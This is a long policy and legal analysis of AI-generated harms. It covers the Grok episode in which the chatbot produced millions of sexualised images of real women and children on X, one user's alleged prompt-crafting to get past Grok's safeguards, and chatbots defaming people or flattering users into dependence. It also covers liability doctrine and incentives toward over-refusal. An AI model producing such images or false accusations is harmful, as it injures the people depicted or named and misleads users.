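Some hosts also make money from the pictures. If a site earned $100 from each one instead of 10 cents, deleting without checking would cost $101, and the site would ignore requests unless *q* was above about 1 in 420. A site whose whole business is non-consensual pornography would lose that business by obeying the law, so seizing its domain may work better than fining it.

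The size of *q* also depends on the victim. She has to find the picture, send a valid request, wait two days, notice that the picture is still there and complain to the FTC. If only one victim in ten would complain, the chance of a fine is at most a tenth of what it would be if everyone did. If a victim never finds the picture, the host receives no request and can't be fined for ignoring one. Li points out that the Act leaves all this work to survivors, who must start again when the picture appears on another site.

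A higher fine would therefore do less than it seems. It would push large platforms to delete everything, which many already have enough reason to do, and it would barely affect hosts that the FTC can't reach. The search engines, payment companies and domain registries that those hosts depend on are easier to pressure. Automated searches for known pictures would ease the burden on victims, especially if platforms shared digital fingerprints of those pictures.

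Making hosts check requests takes a penalty for ignoring valid requests and another for wrongly deleting pictures. In the example, checking becomes the cheapest choice only if wrongly deleting a picture costs the host more than about $120 and *q* is above about 1 in 1,700. The Take It Down Act provides only the first penalty, because it protects hosts that delete in good faith.

### Both errors on one service

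X made both kinds of mistake in the same test, with copies of the same five pictures. It accepted every copyright claim, though the women making the claims didn't exist and their addresses were random. It also left up posts that were, as far as it knew, sexual forgeries of real women who had asked for help.

A host can remove too much and too little at once because its legal risk depends on the kind of complaint. The total number of removals doesn't show either error. If X had removed 25 posts out of 50 after the nudity complaints and none after the false copyright claims, the total would have been the same, but every removal would have helped a woman who had reported a fake nude of herself.

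The same problem affects the argument over whether platforms censor too much or protect too little. A platform can delete lawful posts and ignore abusive ones in the same week, so campaigners for free speech and campaigners for victims can both find real examples. To learn how common each error is, a regulator would need to examine a random sample of the complaints the platform rejected or never answered, as well as a sample of what it removed.

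The FTC could also repeat the Michigan test now that the Act is in force. With the platforms' cooperation on identity checks, it could send them valid requests about AI-generated nudes of invented people, along with false requests about ordinary photographs. The valid requests would measure underenforcement, and the false ones would measure overremoval. A platform could meet the 48-hour limit every time by removing all the pictures in both groups without reviewing them.

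## Grok's sexualised images: a permissive model tied to a social network

The Michigan researchers had to make fake nudes to test how X handles complaints. From late December 2025, X's users made similar images with Grok, the network's own chatbot, using it to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted. The company threatened to punish offenders, but it didn't block such edits until mid-January 2026, after several governments had threatened to suspend the service.

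### What users could ask for

xAI, the company behind Grok, also owned X. In late 2025, X put Grok's image editor directly into the social network. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture on X.

Grok typically refused to make nude images, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but it would put the person in a photograph into revealing clothes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of 50,000 conversations in which Grok made images on X, sorted the abusive requests into overlapping types. About 60% were for something more revealing, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for less clothing or more nudity. Others were for a new pose or more transparent fabric. A filter that detected only nudity would have missed many of these pictures.

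Elon Musk, who controls both companies, at first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). As reports about children increased, he said that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". He also said he had seen "literally zero" nude images of minors, The Quint reported. That could be true and still leave out most of the problem, because it doesn't count images of children in bikinis.

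### How many images Grok made

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) was one of the first attempts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) draws on a day's monitoring of Grok's account by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. The two largest estimates came from The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

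| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Grok's posts | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
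| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of about 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised men, women or children |

Indicator reports Oh's figure as 6,700 a day rather than 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is much more plausible, because CCDH's total averages about 11,000 an hour.

CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children, scaling up from 101 it found in its sample. Because that count is small, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages add further uncertainty. Some of these images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

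The 3 million figure counts sexualised images, not victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some pictures presumably showed invented people, or users who had asked for a picture of themselves. The study of 50,000 conversations looked specifically for intimate images made without consent, and found them in only about 3%. Applying that rate to the 4.6 million images in CCDH's estimate would still give about 140,000 such images in 11 days.

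### Whether the limits worked

X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood. The block on edits applied worldwide. For pictures that Grok generated from scratch, X blocked revealing images of real people only in countries where they were illegal.

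The limits seem to have greatly reduced the share of such images on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that it had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Since it had already fallen by the second announcement, the paywall or some unannounced change probably caused much of the drop.

Grok's website and app remained far more permissive. Users could still get pictures of full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who appeared to be minors. Pictures made there stay private unless somebody shares them, so only the company can measure how common they are.

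Some abuse also continued on X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found non-consensual images throughout the period it covered. Virginia, which has sued over the images, says its investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok in the autumn. Around the same time, xAI told a court that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people.

### What each safeguard could have done

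A refusal or a blocking classifier could have prevented the pictures. X had unusually good information for deciding what to block, because it could see the instruction, the photograph and the account that had posted the photograph. For example, it could have let people edit only photographs they had posted themselves. This wouldn't have established consent, because a man can post a picture of his neighbour, but it would have stopped strangers from getting Grok to sexualise a woman's photograph in the replies to her own post.

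Human reviewers could not have kept up with Grok, which made about 290 images a minute during the 11 days that CCDH studied. At 30 seconds an image, checking each one before publication would have kept about 145 reviewers busy day and night. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). A larger team could have banned repeat offenders sooner, but only after they had published harmful images.

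Takedown was slower still. Grok generated and published a picture in one step, so a woman could complain only after her followers could already see it. Of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29 were still up on 15 January. In one, a user had turned a girl's "before-school selfie" into a bikini picture. After X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the image, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

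Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues from this that regulators should restrict what such a tool can make, instead of chasing individual posts and users. It also criticises country-by-country blocks, because someone abroad can make a fake picture of a British woman that circulates in Britain minutes later. X blocked revealing edits of real people worldwide within about two weeks, which suggests that it could have done so before launch without giving up the rest of the editor. That weakens the usual objection that the same capability has legitimate uses, such as changing what a model is wearing for a clothes shop.

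### The arrests

In a court filing in July 2026, xAI said that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, and that these reports had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports can concern one person and investigations take months. The arrests are the best evidence for the permissive approach, because a user whose request is refused can take the same photograph to another tool without the police ever hearing of it.

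But reports to NCMEC concern children, who appeared in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images, by CCDH's estimate. No comparable organisation used the company's records to help adult women. A woman had to find the picture herself, and the Take It Down Act didn't yet require X to remove it.

The reports may also have left out the most useful evidence. One plaintiff in a lawsuit against xAI alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at 11. According to the suit, xAI reported the case in February but sent only the original photograph. She says the company then did not respond when the police asked for the generated images and for address data that would have helped identify him. If this is true, xAI's poor reporting delayed the remedy for a crime that its permissive model helped him commit.

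### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that Harwood broke its terms of service by using Grok to make CSAM, and that he designed his prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output.

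xAI's terms require users to cover its costs if their conduct leads others to sue it. The company therefore wants Harwood to pay for the lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against xAI. Techdirt objects that xAI is suing a man for using the tool as the company had enabled it to work, after Musk had promoted the trend.

Even if xAI wins, it may recover very little from one man. The clause also can't reduce what xAI owes a victim, who never agreed to its terms. The clause's main effect may be to frighten other users, but it is unlikely to deter anyone already willing to risk a long prison sentence.

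### Suits against the company

Victims are suing xAI in several courts. In California, women who allege that Grok made sexual deepfakes of them have brought a proposed class action, a single case on behalf of everyone in their position. A federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trained Grok further on abusive pictures that Grok had made (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). A claim in London's High Court will test whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

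The first two American states to sue filed separate cases on 23 November 2026. By then SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, owned both X and xAI. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the two complaints.

| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| What it alleges | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and hid the risks | The same kind of deception, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful |
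| Highest penalty per wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other remedies sought | A court order, repayment of consumers and of gains | A permanent court order and repayment of gains |

X's safety team replied that the company prohibits such images, that users deliberately got around its safeguards, and that it has since strengthened them. No court has ruled on the states' allegations.

Both states rely on ordinary consumer protection law, so they can focus on the companies' own promises and conduct and avoid some of the argument over whether Section 230 protects AI output. But a rule against broken safety promises can encourage a company to promise less. Oregon's additional claim doesn't have this problem, because it would apply even to a company that had promised nothing.

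The penalties depend on how the courts count violations. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted separately, so 20 of them would cost at most $500,000. For a company of SpaceX's size, an order to change how Grok handles photographs would matter much more.

### The European and British investigations

Regulators contacted the company quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. In January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, said it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI. Grok responded by posting Ofcom's logo in a bikini, according to Newswav's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X*. Ofcom then opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

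The law gives Ofcom few ways to act sooner. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that even a temporary court order against a service requires nearly as much evidence as a final one. Griffiths suggested a new power to make a company act immediately in urgent cases, with appropriate limits. Such a power would have suited the Grok case well, since most of the known damage happened within two weeks.

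The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, and had not announced an outcome by 3 December 2026. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not list Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing its most dangerous feature by calling it a separate product.

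French prosecutors have also opened an inquiry, and several countries banned Grok, at least temporarily. The inquiry and bans probably help explain why X changed the editor in January. So far, the threat of losing users has prompted change faster than any formal finding that the company broke the law.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Minnesota decided to regulate the software as well as the people who misuse it. Its law, in force from 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate part that the original did not show. Companies can face a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The state senate passed the law unanimously, and all but one member of the house supported it (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

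xAI challenged the law in late July, arguing that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank let Minnesota enforce it in the meantime. Frank found that xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, but didn't assess whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold in a single sentence without reasons. The dispute over free speech therefore remains undecided.

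Masnick (2026), who has little sympathy for xAI, thinks the company is right about the law. In 2020, Minnesota's supreme court upheld the state's existing statute against sharing private sexual images because the statute was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and education. Masnick argues that the new ban lacks such limits. As written, it could stop a woman from making a nude picture of herself, or an artist from working with a consenting human model.

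Minnesota could answer that a tool can't check consent reliably, so an exception for consent would encourage users to lie. That is a good reason for a company to refuse such requests, but a weaker one for a state to forbid every company from fulfilling them. Courts usually demand more precision when the government restricts speech than when a business does.

The EU's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, makes an exception for explicit consent, which must also be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban covers images, video and audio, and applies to sexually explicit activity and intimate parts. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

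Neither law closely fits what happened on X. A bikini covers the parts of the body that both laws mainly concern, so many of Grok's pictures of adults might have been legal under either one. Legislators could widen the definition to include sexualised clothing, but they would have to distinguish an abusive edit from a swimwear advertisement. The laws are a better fit for Grok's website and app, where AI Forensics found full nudity.

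Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had yet to enforce its existing rules. A ban is easier to apply to a single forbidden image, whereas a case about a platform's risk assessment can take years. But the ban will achieve little if the Commission takes just as long to enforce it.

### How far the case generalises

The Grok case is strong evidence that banning users and removing images are not enough for sexual images of real people. It's weaker evidence against permissive models in general, because xAI's monitoring seems to have been badly understaffed. A company with a permissive model and hundreds of reviewers might still catch a fraud network before most victims had paid.

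One company owned the model, the image editor and the social network. This made the harm worse, because users needed no other app and the pictures appeared under the victim's own post. It also made the harm easier to stop, because the company could change the editor, remove the posts and see who had requested which images, a record that a host normally lacks.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines the opposite extreme, the anonymous forum 4chan, where people post photographs and ask others to make the person shown appear naked. Volunteers do this with models such as Stable Diffusion, which they can run on their own computers, beyond any company's control. The targets increasingly include ordinary people as well as celebrities. A ban on offering nudification tools would do little about volunteers who already have them, so stopping them would fall to the forum's moderators and the police.

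## Whether the law treats an AI provider as a host or as a maker

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) says the case could test how far AI companies can rely on Section 230, the American law that protects hosts from liability for users' posts. If a model's output counts as the user's content, many such suits will fail at the start. If it counts as the company's own content, or as the result of a defective product, the company will have to defend its safeguards in court.

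### The test in Section 230

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A post can therefore have several providers, and a service that helped create it isn't protected. Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a libelous post doesn't meet that test, but adding the false accusation does.

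Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her new business partner has ever been in trouble with the law. He has no convictions, but the chatbot replies that he was convicted of fraud in 2014.

One argument for protecting the AI company is that a chatbot writes nothing until a user asks. In an article in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, the lawyer Louis Shaheen concludes that the statute's wording covers AI companies because their output stems from users' prompts. He considers this result harmful and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm. The argument is strong when the user supplies the unlawful part. The woman only asked a question, but if she had typed the accusation herself and asked for a more elegant version, the libel would be hers.

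Veronica Arias, also in The Regulatory Review's collection, argues that the company can't be the speaker because the model learned everything from text other people wrote. But nobody wrote that the partner was a fraudster. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that models generally predict likely words and don't copy from a particular source. ChatGPT once falsely reported that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he writes about them.

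Opponents of immunity base their case on the fact that the model writes the text itself. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it would not be a defence when ChatGPT itself creates unlawful content. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* also quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that immunity would leave the libelled person with nobody to sue. A defamatory Facebook post has an author who can be sued, but here the woman asked an honest question and the model isn't a legal person.

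Jess Miers, another law professor, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. She now tells Reason that developers are at least partial creators of what their models write, so the statute doesn't cover them. But she finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. She would like a new immunity written for generative AI.

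Henderson and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every system, because models produce text in different ways.

| How the system produces an answer | Would Section 230 protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts new text from its training | Usually not | The system composes the content |
| It only quotes existing pages | Probably | Courts have protected the snippets in search results |
| It finds pages and paraphrases them | Uncertain | The summary may contain claims that none of the pages made |
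| The company's contractors wrote examples to train it | Less likely than if users had supplied the feedback | The company shaped the message |

Even a system that only quotes can create new harm. Henderson and colleagues describe one that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted a medical site's list of things *not* to do. The system turned the site's warnings into dangerous advice by presenting them as instructions.

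### What courts have decided about generative tools

The most direct rulings concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims bought nearly worthless shares in a Chinese company after seeing advertisements for investment groups. They alleged that the scammers used Meta's advertising tools, one of which writes new text and generates images.

A Reuters journalist tested Meta's AI ad tool by requesting an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added lines that were not in the request, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a proven system. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg held that such wording was Meta's creation even if scammers had inspired it, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the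 opinion.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by financial professionals whom scammers were impersonating in similar advertisements. The shares in that scheme lost about 90% of their value within minutes, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2026). These plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that Meta had helped to write them. Seeborg treated the algorithms as neutral tools and held that Section 230 barred the claims.

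Other rulings from the same federal district are similar. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a judge let an Australian mining magnate sue over fake cryptocurrency endorsements because it was unclear how much Meta's tools had contributed to them. American Banker reports that the case has since moved into discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. But in *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that a platform doesn't lose its protection by using AI to moderate users' posts.

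Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about *Bouck*, object that a generative tool works the same way whether the advertiser is honest or not, so it should count as neutral too. They also warn about the word "creation", because the creator of false advertising can be liable without knowing about it, while someone who merely contributes to another person's false advertising is usually liable only if they knew. Their neutrality argument seems weak on these facts, because this tool allegedly added false claims, while a tool that sends an advertisement to likely buyers doesn't change its claims.

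Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June, because the victims were now accusing Meta itself of making false statements that led people to buy shares. A federal law bars class actions of that kind under state law. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as a familiar trap, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 ruins the rest of the case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

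No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects the text that a chatbot such as ChatGPT produces. Daily Journal notes that none has explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI, and Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August client memo, still calls it a question of first impression. Courts also have not said how detailed a prompt must be before the answer counts as the user's. That would matter in the Grok suits, where users chose both the photograph and the change to it.

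AI companies have avoided the question of whether the law treats them as hosts or makers. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 when a radio host sued it for defamation, and neither did Character Technologies when a bereaved mother sued over its chatbot. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) suggests that the companies would rather win on other grounds than risk a ruling that removes the defence for everyone.

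Appeals over Section 230 will also come later. In August 2026, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately against rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Nguyen, 2026). Techdirt objects that Section 230 was valuable mainly because it ended bad lawsuits before they became expensive. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case early under Section 230, but if the judge refuses, it may have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal.

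### Suing over the design

Most people who sue AI companies claim that the product was defectively designed or that the company was careless, which avoids an argument about who wrote the answer. To prove a design defect, they generally must show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by showing that a safer one was practical. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed the victim a duty of care and caused the injury by breaking it. Both claims concern the company's own conduct, so Section 230 is less of an obstacle. Snapchat's maker, for example, has had to defend a lawsuit over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving.

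The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the company's app. She alleged that the app's design encouraged emotional dependence and lacked basic protections such as age checks. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care because a chatbot that imitates a person poses foreseeable risks, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

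The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about the ideas it expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to age checks but harder to apply to refusals, because a claim that a model should have declined to discuss suicide concerns both its design and its words. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the question in this case. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims are making a similar claim about GPT-4o.

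*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a claim based on what a model says can fail. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact. It also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, because it had worked to reduce such errors. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model sometimes invented things, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

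Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let a defamation claim proceed in Delaware. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of rape and a false claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Google didn't argue that the statements were true, and it didn't include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissal. Unlike Walters, Starbuck says he repeatedly warned the company, including in two letters that its lawyers received before any of the 22 statements.

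Starbuck is far from winning. Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is merely possible, so Judge Adams accepted for now a chatbot-generated figure of 2,843,917 users who had received falsehoods about Starbuck. That figure is unreliable because it comes from a model that invents criminal records. As a public figure, Starbuck must also eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

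If repeated warnings can establish that a company knew its chatbot was defaming someone, defamation law will work for chatbots rather like notice and takedown. Complying would be harder for the company than for a host, which can delete a post. The company would have to change what the model may write about that person in future answers.

### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds. Texas also sued in October, accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of breaking consumer protection law with a chatbot that gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas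 Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

| Legal theory in the eight suits | What the states allege |
|---|---|
| False claims of safety (the main charge) | OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions |
| Manipulative design | Models flattered users and imitated emotion to make them dependent |
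| Children's data | OpenAI collected data from minors without proper consent and did too little to check ages; Montana sues under its privacy law |
| Autonomous agents | Agents, which act on a user's behalf, may commit computer crimes or deceive people; Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of them a separate claim |

By early December, no court seemed to have ruled on any of these allegations. Several courts will now consider much the same claims and may disagree.

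Like the states suing over Grok, these states can largely avoid Section 230 by focusing on the company's own promises. But a ruling on the main charge may not clarify much about which safeguards the law requires, because a state could win by proving that OpenAI exaggerated how well its guardrails worked, without the court deciding how good they should have been. The claims about manipulative design would address that question more directly.

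### Whether an answer is protected speech

AI companies also invoke the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech. It applies to private lawsuits too, because a court that awards damages is using government power. Speakers can still be liable for defamation or for speech that helps someone commit a crime, but their state of mind often matters.

To show how high this barrier can be, Henderson and colleagues cite a manual for contract killers that a reader used to murder three people. A federal appeals court let a suit against the publisher proceed in 1997, but the publisher had conceded, unusually, that it intended to assist criminals. In another case, a court found a publisher not liable for an encyclopedia that showed a deadly mushroom as edible. An AI company that tries to prevent dangerous answers is much more like the encyclopedia's publisher than the manual's.

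In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge said the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and wasn't prepared to treat them as speech at that stage, but she allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech. That may prove the stronger argument, because a law that punishes answers about abortion or explosives restricts what people can read, even if a model's output is not itself speech.

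Tran suggests that a ruling that a chatbot's output isn't speech would also remove the basis for Section 230 immunity. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the statute refers to "information", and a court could decide that the output is information without deciding whether it is speech.

The next ruling may come from a case over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Until an appeals court decides the issue, a company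 that raises this defence can't be sure it will succeed.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host only for information that a user provided, such as an uploaded photograph. An answer composed by a model fits that description badly. The Regional Court of Munich has applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The overviews had wrongly connected two Munich publishers with scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court held that the text was Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, Techdirt reports. None of the linked sources had made the connection. Henderson and colleagues predicted this problem for systems that paraphrase what they find.

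The DSA can still apply to parts of a chatbot. A service that stores or publishes what users upload may be a host for that material, and one that searches the web may be a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a search engine as "very large". A designated service must assess the serious risks it creates, take reasonable steps to reduce them and submit to outside audits. A company can have these duties without gaining a host's protection, because designation doesn't turn the chatbot's answers into users' content.

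The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

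The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules could matter a great deal when only the developer has records of a model's safety testing.

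But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Neither Starbuck nor the victims of a share scam could use it. A woman shown in a fake nude could claim only if she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, and she would still have to show that a defect in the system caused it.

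It is also unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's harmful answers, because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court decided under the older rules that a newspaper wasn't defective merely because a column gave harmful health advice. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice could be treated as defective software or only as a source of bad information. The first view seems more natural, since the company designs and tests the system that generates the advice, but European courts will have to decide.

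A separate proposal from 2022 would have helped people prove claims based on a company's fault, including claims for some harms the directive doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims therefore depend on the law of each member state.

### How each classification affects the safeguards

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the classification matters. Suppose a company earns 2 cents each time its chatbot answers a certain kind of medical question, and each answer is worth $1 to the user. One answer in a million causes an injury costing $100,000, an average of 10 cents per answer. A better safeguard would cost 0.5 cents per answer and reduce the average harm to 3 cents.

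| Legal rule | Profit without the safeguard | Profit with the safeguard | Profit from refusing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | 0 | Answers without the safeguard |
| Liability for every injury | −8 cents | −1.5 cents | 0 | Refuses |
| Liability only for unreasonable design | −8 cents | 1.5 cents | 0 | Answers with the safeguard |

The last rule produces the best result here, because the answer is worth much more than the remaining harm. A court would find it unreasonable to omit a safeguard that costs 0.5 cents and prevents 7 cents of harm. But people who are still injured receive nothing under this rule, whereas liability for every injury would compensate them.

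The Michigan test on X is good evidence that immunity weakens the pressure on companies to act, since X removed the fake nudes only when the reports relied on copyright law. But companies have other reasons to refuse requests. Their chatbots have declined many prompts on controversial topics, although answering them carried little legal risk. Section 230 also doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law, so the duty to report CSAM would remain.

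A limited immunity could discourage careful design. Henderson and colleagues note that examples written by a company's own contractors may make a model safer but weaken the company's claim that the content came from others. Crowell & Moring advises platforms that want immunity to avoid prompts and defaults that steer output according to its content, but many safety measures steer output in this way.

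This danger is probably smaller for a blocking classifier, which withholds an answer without adding anything to it. *Ryan* protected moderation by AI, and Section 230 separately protects good-faith efforts to restrict objectionable material. Safe completion is legally riskier because the model writes a substitute for what the user requested. If that substitute injures someone, the company will struggle to argue that it is another person's content.

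Whether liability for every output leads to over-refusal depends on how much the company earns from answering. If the company in the example earned 4 cents per answer instead of 2, it could install the safeguard, compensate everyone injured and still make 0.5 cents. Carmakers pay for injuries caused by defects and still sell cars, because the price covers that cost. A chatbot company with free users or a flat subscription can't easily charge more for a risky question, so it has more reason to refuse.

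In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal. OpenAI didn't explain most of these blocks, but several of the names belonged to people who had complained about false statements. Blocking a name prevents the libel, but also prevents accurate answers about that person and everyone else with the same name.

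A duty of reasonable design requires a court to examine how well the safeguards work. *Walters* is encouraging because OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it win. But its warnings helped too, and a warning costs much less than a more accurate model. If courts accept warnings as sufficient, providers will improve their warnings more than their safeguards.

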